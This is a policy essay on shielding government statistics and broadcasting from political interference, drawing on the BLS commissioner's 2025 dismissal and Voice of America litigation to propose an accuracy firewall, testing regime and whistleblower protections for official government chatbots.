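The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recognises 16 statistical agencies and units, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau. A 2018 law requires their work to be timely, accurate and objective. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024) turned those duties into detailed rules that bind both the agencies and units and their parent departments.

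Each unit decides what to publish, what each publication contains and when to release it. The parent department must let the unit publish without outside clearance and can't alter its figures without permission from the unit's head. Statisticians can answer reporters' questions about their figures without the department editing their answers, unless the answers touch on policy, budgets, management or legal matters.

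The rule also protects the timing of releases. Before each year begins, a unit must publish the dates of its regular releases, and it must publicly explain any later change. An official who wanted to hold back a bad jobs report until after an election would have to move a date that was already public. The unit must release the figures to everyone at the same time, with limited exceptions, and other department staff may not comment on them beforehand. One long-standing exception gives the president an early look at major economic figures. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong jobs report came out, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing it. The tweet gave traders a hint about the figures but couldn't change them.

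Officials can still influence which subjects are covered, because each unit must consult its parent department about which statistics would be useful. A labor secretary can ask for figures on gig work, for example, but can't choose what they show. A chatbot needs much the same division between choosing subjects and determining the answers.

The ban on altering figures covers anything the parent department distributes, so it would arguably apply to a Labor Department chatbot that misreported the unemployment rate. It wouldn't apply to America.gov, because GSA, which runs that site, is not the bureau's parent. There also isn't much evidence yet of how well departments obey the rule. Inspectors general must review compliance at least once every three years, but the first reviews can't start until December 10, 2026.

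### The commissioner's dismissal

On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that the economy added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 (ANI, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*). Within hours, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He called the report "rigged" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*).

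The accusation was implausible because commissioners don't produce the figures. A group of former commissioners said the commissioner "simply reports on what the data show", according to Wealth Professional's *Trump says the jobs data was “rigged”*. William Beach, commissioner in Trump's first term, recalled a 500,000-job revision during his tenure. He and Erica Groshen, commissioner under President Obama, called the firing "baseless" in a joint letter quoted by PolitiFact.

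The dismissal didn't break the 2024 rule, which protects the statistics but not the person in charge of them. Under the U.S. Code, the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the provision sets no conditions for removal.

The figures themselves seem to have stayed free of manipulation. William Wiatrowski, a longtime BLS official, took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025). A year later, Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that no evidence of manipulation had emerged and that the bureau had kept announcing job losses in some months. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, on August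 7, 2026, hours after the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee and that career staff would approve any change of method. But more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it had shrunk the sample behind the consumer price index for lack of resources. The administration is also removing job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work mostly on policy. Groshen fears that statisticians will be among them, Mutikani reported.

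### Voice of America

Voice of America (VOA) began broadcasting in 1942 to counter Nazi propaganda. A 1994 law created a firewall meant to prevent "interference by any US government official" in its reporting, according to CJR's *VOA's Legal Fight for Independence* (2026). VOA's parent agency, the US Agency for Global Media, supervises budgets and logistics but must respect the journalists' professional independence.

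Michael Pack, Trump's choice to run the agency, took over in June 2020 and fired the heads of several networks. He also declined to renew journalists' visas and had reporters investigated for supposed political bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. In October the agency repealed the regulation that spelled out the firewall.

Executives sued after Pack suspended them. According to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, the Justice Department replied that Voice of America's journalism was government speech and that Pack could control it. Judge Beryl Howell rejected that argument on November 20. In a passage quoted by Voice of America, she wrote that the networks were not meant to uncritically promote any one official's political views, including the president's. Her injunction barred Pack from interfering in personnel decisions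 and, with some exceptions, from investigating journalistic content. The journalists won on the First Amendment but lost some other claims, and Howell declined to hold that they had the same rights as reporters at a private newspaper.

Congress responded by passing a law at the start of 2021 under which the networks' heads can be appointed or removed only if a separate board approves by majority vote. The board has seven members from both parties, and the Senate must confirm them.

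After returning to office in January 2025, Trump fired six of the seven. In March, the agency put Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, and about 1,300 of its employees on leave. In July, it told Abramowitz to accept a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, or lose his post. Its letter removing him was dated August 1, the day Trump fired McEntarfer.

Abramowitz sued and won. Writing for three judges of the D.C. Circuit in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) held in November 2026 that the agency's leaders had "ignored that statute" by acting without the board. McEntarfer could hardly have made the same argument, because Congress had given nobody else a say in her removal.

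The ruling protected the director's post better than it protected the broadcaster. Before the shutdown, Voice of America worked in 49 languages. By October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, published by the campaign website Save VOA. Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026) reported that a judge had found that March that Lake, a Trump ally who led the cuts, had run the agency unlawfully, which voided her layoffs. Ten days later the same judge cleared the way for more than 1,000 employees to return, but an appeals court paused that part of the order.

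Four employees and two press freedom groups have also sued over the broadcasts that remain, alleging that political appointees suppressed coverage of anti-government protests in Iran. A spokesperson told CJR that the agency must ensure journalism that "clearly presents US policies". Voice of America's charter does require it to present American policy as well as accurate news, but it can explain policy without leaving out protests.

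### Why the numbers survived and the broadcasts didn't

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Voice of America |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, with the details in a budget office rule | A statute, which Congress strengthened in 2021 |
| Appointments | The president can dismiss the commissioner | A board must approve the director's removal |
| Budget and staff | Little protection; the bureau has cut some surveys | Little protection; the agency closed most services |
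| Clarity of the line | High: a figure, a method and a release date | Lower: the charter covers both news and US policy |
| Who could sue | A dismissed commissioner has no obvious claim | The director, executives and journalists have all sued |
| Result so far | The commissioner lost her job, but the figures appear sound | The director won in court, but most of the broadcasts stopped |

The clear line probably helped a lot to protect the jobs figures. Many people work on each figure, following a published method, so an appointee who wanted a better number would have to involve several of them and then explain why the number didn't fit the method. There is much more room to disagree about whether a news editor chose the right story.

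A right to sue matters most when it comes from a specific statute. In September 2026, three employees of *Stars and Stripes*, a military newspaper partly funded by the Pentagon, asked a judge to stop the Pentagon from firing them. Two had given an interview about the paper's independence. The judge refused, finding that they had spoken as part of their official duties and so were unlikely to win under the First Amendment (Kunzelman 2026, *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*). Abramowitz could rely on a statute, so he only had to show that the board hadn't voted and didn't need to win a free speech argument.

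### Dividing control of a chatbot

A firewall for official chatbots could take its narrow scope from the statistics rule and its protection against dismissal from Voice of America. Congress would create a small accuracy office of career staff, for example inside GSA for America.gov, and an outside board to oversee it. They would share control with political officials as follows:

| Decision | Political officials | Accuracy office | Outside board |
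|---|---|---|---|
| Which subjects the service covers | Decide, in public and in advance | Tests the effect of each limit | Rejects limits aimed at a single fact |
| Factual instructions, filters and sources | May submit evidence | Decides | Hears appeals |
| Accuracy tests | See results when the public does | Writes and runs them | Approves the standard |
| Choice of model | Set the budget and security needs | Sets the minimum accuracy | Settles disputes |
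| Head of the accuracy office | May recommend someone | No role | Appoints and removes |

No one, including the head of the accuracy office, could order a specific factual answer. The head would have to justify a disputed answer under a standard published before anyone asked the question.

The rules on which subjects a chatbot may decline need the most detail, because officials could otherwise use them to remove embarrassing facts. A limit should cover a whole subject, take effect only after perhaps 30 days' public notice, and direct users to another source. An agency shouldn't be able to drop a subject that the law requires it to explain, so a weather service chatbot would have to answer questions about hurricanes. The accuracy office could suspend a subject at once if tests showed dangerous errors, but it would have to publish the test results.

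Congress should put these rules in a statute. GSA could adopt them sooner as policy, but it could also repeal them quickly, as Pack's agency did with its own firewall regulation within months of his arrival. The statute should also let the head of the accuracy office sue over an unlawful removal, as Abramowitz did.

Even a statute might not protect the firewall. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court confirmed that presidents can generally remove the heads of agencies, so a president could fire the outside board. The head of the accuracy office would keep the job only if courts continue to accept the arrangement that let Abramowitz keep his. In *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (Reason, 2026), law professor Jonathan Adler writes that he expects the administration to seek further review of the Abramowitz ruling.

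### Consent without an author

Firewalls around reports depend on people who can refuse. For example, the editors of the CDC's weekly report kept publishing when Paul Alexander demanded a halt. A chatbot's answer has no human author who could refuse. A model will usually follow a new line in its system prompt within seconds. Its training may lead it to reject some false instructions, but it may follow the same instructions if they are worded slightly differently.

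The refusal therefore has to come from whoever controls the settings. The software could block any change to factual instructions, filters or sources until two named career employees had approved it. Statistical units already control access to confidential data in a similar way. They decide who may see it and log each person's access. The approvers would need protection too, or an official could replace them with more willing colleagues.

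An agency can't lock the controls that a private developer holds, but the contract could name the accuracy office as the only part of the government allowed to request factual changes to the federal version. It could also direct the developer to send that office the notices GSA now requires when a change makes a model less truthful. If the developer offers fixed versions of its model, the agency could keep using the old one until the office has tested the new one.

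None of this controls how the developer trains its next model. A company that wanted to please the White House could change its model's answers without being asked, and an owner with strong political views might do so for personal reasons. The accuracy office's tests might detect the change, but the office could only respond by rejecting the model. If every available model had the same fault, the office would have to rely on better sources and instructions, or stop covering the subject.

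### Four requests

Suppose a political appointee notices that a benefits chatbot still gives $967 as the maximum monthly federal payment to an individual under Supplemental Security Income. That was the 2025 amount, and it rose to $994 in January 2026. The appointee should report the mistake, and the accuracy office should check the published rate and correct the chatbot's answer the same day. Under the firewall, a politician's request isn't in itself a reason to distrust a correction. If Congress later changed the payment, the chatbot would have to give the new amount, because that political decision would have changed the fact.

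Suppose the America.gov chatbot contradicts the president, and an hour later an official asks that it stop answering questions about the 2020 election. The accuracy office would refuse, because the limit would single out one election and take effect without notice. The official could instead propose that, starting in 30 days, the chatbot decline questions about any past election and refer users to the National Archives. The office would then check that the limit didn't also block questions about how to register to vote.

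If the official went ahead, the firewall would allow it, even if the real motive was avoiding embarrassment. This substantial gap exists because an agency must be able to decide what its service is for, and no test can reliably distinguish caution from embarrassment as an official's motive. But the official would have to announce the limit, defend it for a month and give up answers about elections the president's party had won.

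The third request comes from a health secretary who wants the chatbot to add that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism. This request dictates a specific factual answer, so the accuracy office would refuse it and invite the secretary to submit evidence. The secretary might then put the sentence on the CDC's website and wait for the chatbot to retrieve it, so the office has to control the chatbot's sources as well as its instructions. It could keep the page in the collection as a record of the department's position, but use independent assessments for the evidence.

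The secretary would still control vaccine policy, but not what the chatbot says about the scientific evidence. If the government recommends vaccines against 11 diseases instead of 18, the chatbot must report that accurately, whatever the staff think of it. In the same answer, it could say that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism.

A request to switch models is harder to classify. An official may want a cheaper or more secure model, or one that gives more convenient answers, and the paperwork could look the same. The statistics rule addresses a similar problem by requiring a department to coordinate with the head of a statistical unit before buying software that could affect the unit's core duties. If the department and the unit's head can't agree, the unit can buy its own software.

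For a chatbot, the accuracy office would put the same questions to the current model and the proposed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current model gets 475 out of 500 right and the proposed one gets 470. On the 40 questions about climate, however, the current model gets 38 right and the proposed one 22, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The office should block the switch until better sources or instructions fix the problem. It should set a minimum score for each subject, because a model can fail on one subject and still have a high overall score.

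An accuracy office won't always have time to test a model before agencies start using it. It couldn't have overruled Trump's order in February 2026 that agencies stop using Anthropic's models, but it could have tested the replacement as soon as it went live and suspended answers on any subject where they had become unreliable.

### Should unelected staff speak for the government?

An official chatbot speaks in the government's name, and voters choose who runs the government. Kratsios's argument for political direction of research is therefore stronger here, particularly since the law generally lets elected officials decide what the government says. Under this design, unelected staff could overrule a president on an answer that millions of users see, and the president could not dismiss the person in charge.

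Voice of America is an extreme case. Six of the seven seats on its board are empty, so the board can't vote to remove anyone, and Adler argues in Reason that in practice the president can do nothing to replace the director. Trump emptied those seats and can nominate new members, but the Senate might refuse to confirm them. A fixed term for the head of the accuracy office would at least limit how long such a deadlock could last.

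Staff can also be wrong or have political views of their own. The federal scientists who deliberately looked for the worst case for right whales were career employees. The accuracy office would also decide which questions are factual. It might treat "Is the border secure?" as a factual question, even though the answer depends on how many illegal crossings a person is willing to accept. The office could then contradict the president on a political judgment while claiming only to report evidence.

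The main reply is that the firewall covers only findings, not policy. A president could abandon climate targets, cut benefits or recommend fewer vaccines, and the chatbot would have to explain each decision correctly. Officials could dispute any finding in speeches and on their own web pages. They would lose only the power to pass off their view as what the evidence shows. The jobs report already works this way. Career economists calculate the unemployment rate, and few people think they run economic policy as a result.

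That reply is convincing for benefit amounts, election results and the cause of global warming. It is less convincing for whether the border is secure. There, the office should give the number of crossings and attribute any verdict to whoever holds it. If staff can't separate the evidence from the judgment, the chatbot should give the administration's position and label it as such. Officials would then control some answers that are arguably factual, but staff could defend a count of crossings much more easily than a verdict on border security.

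## Who could report interference, and who would investigate it?

A firewall only works if someone who sees an official break it can report it. With a government chatbot, the witness could be an agency employee who receives the official's request, or an employee of the reseller or integrator that set up the chatbot. If the official wanted to change the model itself, the developer's engineers and lawyers would probably see the request. Outside evaluators, who test models under agreements with developers, might notice the effects of the change.

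Suppose an official asks that a federal chatbot say studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, and that it describe the 2020 election result as disputed. Both answers would mislead people, but giving them is probably lawful, since the First Amendment doesn't require the government to tell the truth. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts or serious dangers, so they cover reports of these requests poorly.

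### Agency staff

The U.S. Congress came closest to addressing the problem in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*. Section 110 defines censorship as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis ...". The Senate committee behind the act had heard that employees feared retaliation for reporting such censorship, according to Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*. Rick Piltz had no such provision when his leak exposed the White House's climate edits in 2005.

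But the employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship breaks a law, rule or regulation, poses a substantial and specific danger to people's health or safety, or amounts to gross mismanagement, gross waste or an abuse of authority. The vaccine request probably qualifies, because parents who believed the answer might leave their children unprotected. The election request doesn't endanger anyone's health, and an election result may not count as "research, analysis, or technical information". An employee could call the request an abuse of authority, but the official could reply that the agency was only deciding what its website discusses, and the act generally excludes complaints about lawful policy decisions.

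A scientific integrity policy might supply the missing "rule". If so, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department weakened both their policies and their employees' legal protection when they removed the references to political interference.

The act's protection is otherwise broad. It covers spoken reports, and reports to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing. The employee doesn't have to be right, as long as a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably agree. Employees can also go to a journalist, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. The act doesn't cover employees of the FBI or the main intelligence agencies.

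Nondisclosure agreements could still discourage people from reporting interference. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reported in September that the administration was considering drastically expanding their use. The 2012 act requires every such agreement to state that it doesn't override whistleblower rights, but an employee who has just signed one may not want to test that in court.

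### Contractors' employees

An employee of a reseller or integrator may have a stronger claim to whistleblower protection than a civil servant. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report an abuse of authority relating to a contract. The law defines such abuse as an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with "the successful performance of a contract". If a contract calls for accurate answers, an official who demands a false one is arguably preventing its performance, whether the subject is vaccines or an election.

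The protection applies only to reports to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, the officials who manage the contract, and managers at the company who handle misconduct, but not journalists. The section also protects employees but not the company, so a reseller that complained could still lose its contract. A request to change only the version of a model sold to the public might not relate to a federal contract, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

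An engineer fired for reporting a request would complain to the agency's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to rehire the engineer, even though one of the agency's own officials may have made the request. USAID OIG's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* explains that the engineer can sue if the agency head denies relief or hasn't acted within 210 days of the complaint.

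A company may not retaliate at an official's request, but there is also a loophole that allows it if the official had authority to give the order and the company had no discretion to refuse it. The U.S. Senate passed its *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) on May 21. The bill is meant to protect contractors' employees when a federal employee orders a reprisal. The House passed its own version unanimously in July, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026). On November 30 the House took up the Senate bill but postponed action after a quorum objection, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

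### Developers' employees and outside evaluators

Section 4712 also covers a developer's staff if the developer supplies the government and counts as a contractor or subcontractor, as it may. Otherwise, its staff depend mainly on state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees of companies that train the most powerful models, but it focuses on catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. False vaccine advice could conceivably harm more than 50 people, but not in one incident or in any of the listed ways.

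The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. A draft federal bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could suspend this law.

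The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and a worker who proved retaliation would be reinstated with double back pay. An employee who reported the vaccine request might be protected because of the danger to public health. One who reported the election request probably wouldn't be, unless they could show that the company had broken a federal law, for example by advertising neutral answers while secretly slanting them.

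The bill went to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise several gaps. The bill doesn't protect someone who refuses an order, which matters a great deal for an engineer told to install a false instruction. They also object that an employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as proof that it had dealt with the danger.

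Outside evaluators are the least protected. They usually work for a separate organisation, not as employees or contractors of the developer they test, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly covers them. Narrow definitions of who is covered have excluded whistleblowers before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under a 2002 corporate fraud law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company.

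| Who reports the request | Law | False answer about vaccines | False answer about the 2020 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency employee | 2012 act | Probably protected | Doubtful |
| Contractor's employee | Section 4712 | Probably protected | Arguably protected |
| Developer's employee | SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected |
| Developer's employee | Federal AI bill, if passed | Possibly protected | Probably not protected |
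| Outside evaluator | None clearly applies | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Congress could fix much of this by protecting anyone who reports that an official asked for a change to a factual answer without offering evidence. Protecting every complaint about a wrong answer in the same way would be a mistake, because chatbots make many ordinary errors, while requests from officials are rarer and easier to verify.

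### How long Rick Bright waited

Legal protection is less useful if it comes late. Until April 2020, Rick Bright ran the HHS office that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies. The department then moved him to a narrower job at NIH. On May 5 he complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. He alleged that HHS had punished him for resisting the wide use of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 when there was no good evidence for it. HHS disputed his account.

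Within days, his lawyers said, OSC found reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation and asked HHS to reinstate him for 45 days while it investigated. He didn't get his job back. The special counsel can normally ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to order a temporary reinstatement like this. But the board had been without members since March 2019.

Bright testified to Congress nine days after filing his complaint, so the public heard his story quickly, but HHS did not settle the case until August 2021, 15 months after he complained and under a new president. He had resigned in October 2020. His lawyers said he would receive back pay and compensation for distress and damage to his reputation. The settlement did not resolve whether political officials had overridden scientific advice. The Food and Drug Administration had already withdrawn its emergency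 authorisation for the two drugs in June 2020 because of new evidence that they were unlikely to work.

### Weaker watchdogs

Someone in Bright's position would now find these bodies less independent. In February 2025 President Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger. A court briefly reinstated him, but he dropped his lawsuit in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. Trump then made his veterans affairs secretary the acting special counsel, and later gave that role to his trade representative.

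Trump also fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. For about six months in 2025, the board had only one member and could not decide appeals from its judges' rulings. It regained a quorum in October, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* its members presumably know that the president can fire them.

In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at HHS and the EPA. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She declined to reinstate those who had sued, partly because he could give notice and fire them again. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, and some of their websites and hotlines went offline. It later released part of the money. In June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many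 Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

The reclassification of about 50,000 career posts could affect whistleblowers more directly. The 2012 act protects people in "covered positions", which under federal law exclude posts that the government has exempted because of their policy-making character. Under the personnel office's February 2026 rule, reclassified staff must rely on their own agencies to protect them from retaliation, and can't take a complaint to OSC or appeal a dismissal to the board. An agency might well argue that someone who decides what answers a public chatbot gives has a policy job.

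### Complaints about answers

The memorandum on unbiased AI doesn't make up for this. Vought tells agencies and vendors to collect complaints, but these cover a model's answers rather than any request to change the model. The complaints also go to the agency or the vendor, either of which may have made the change. The memorandum sets no deadline for a reply, names no outside investigator and doesn't protect the person who complains.

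An official could even use this route to interfere. If a chatbot correctly answered that Joe Biden won in 2020, an appointee could report the answer as partisan, and the vendor would have a complaint on file that seemed to justify changing the answer. Still, the complaints could be useful evidence if agencies kept them, because a sudden rise one afternoon would help an investigator work out when an answer had changed.

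### What an investigation would need

An investigator's first job would be to stop anyone from destroying records. Lost drafts and deleted texts hampered the Dorian investigators. Within a day of a credible report, the agency and its vendors should have to preserve every version of the system prompt, the filter rules, the document collection, the share of questions sent to each model, and officials' messages about the chatbot. A change log would already contain some of this.

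The investigator would also need enough technical access to run both the old and new settings. Suppose a chatbot began to hedge about vaccines on the day the agency changed both the chatbot's system prompt and its documents. The investigator could ask the same question 100 times with only the prompt changed, then 100 times with only the documents changed, to see which change produced the hedging. This test works only if the developer still has the old model, so contracts should require developers to keep each version available for perhaps a year.

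The investigator must be able to question people above the agency to find out who wanted the change, and should also be able to decide whether they broke the rules. No single body did both in the Dorian case.

A deadline matters more for a chatbot than for a report, because the chatbot keeps giving the wrong answer during the investigation. The investigation could have two stages, with a technical finding due after 14 days and a finding about motive due after 90. If this system had existed when America.gov began refusing questions about the 2020 election, investigators might have found that nobody had touched the settings and cleared GSA within two weeks. If they had found a change, the agency should have had to restore the earlier version unless it could produce evidence that the old answers were wrong.

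The final report should be public. It should quote the request, name the senior officials responsible and include their replies. Without a public report, as Bright's settlement shows, a whistleblower may get compensation while the public never learns whether the allegation was true.

### Who could carry it out

| Investigator | Independence | Whom it can question | Who can limit its report |
|---|---|---|---|
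| Inspector general | The president can remove the head | Staff of its own agency | The agency can claim that parts are privileged |
| GAO | Works for Congress; the president can't fire its head | Officials who agree to an interview | GAO decides, after the agency comments |
| Outside panel | Depends on who sets it up | Depends on its powers | Usually whoever set it up |
| Embedded evaluator | Works by agreement with the developer | The developer's staff | The developer can redact parts |

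An inspector general can obtain an agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. GSA's inspector general would be the natural choice for America.gov, but the White House office that built the site has no inspector general. Its staff could decline to answer, much as the White House science office ignored NASA's investigators.

The GAO is safer from dismissal and can examine several agencies at once. It accepts requests from the senior minority member of a congressional committee, so the president's party can't easily prevent a review. But it can't compel officials to give interviews. If an agency withholds records, the GAO can sue, although the president or the White House budget director can block suits over some internal documents. GAO reviews tend to be slow, and in its 2022 report on health agencies the GAO did not rule on individual allegations.

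Congress could give an outside panel the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, as it did for the commission on the September 11 attacks, which had five members from each party. A standing panel would be better than one created after each scandal, because Congress might take months to agree on the members, and records could disappear in that time.

None of these bodies is likely to have many people who can examine how a model works. Independent AI evaluators do, and two developers have let them work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced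 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Someone inside the company could see a change in training that no outside test could explain. But the companies set up these arrangements to examine safety risks, not political requests, and evaluators can't question the officials who made them. America.gov also uses models from Google and xAI, which aren't part of either arrangement.

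Redaction is the harder problem. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for research methods. That reason wouldn't apply to an email in which an official asks for a different answer about vaccines. But the email might count as confidential government information under GSA's contract terms, so the developer could feel obliged to redact it even if it were the most important evidence in the report.

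The GAO or a standing panel should therefore lead the investigation and hire evaluators for the technical work. The developer could ask to remove trade secrets, but the lead investigator would decide. Neither the developer nor the agency could remove the request under investigation or the name of the senior official who made it.
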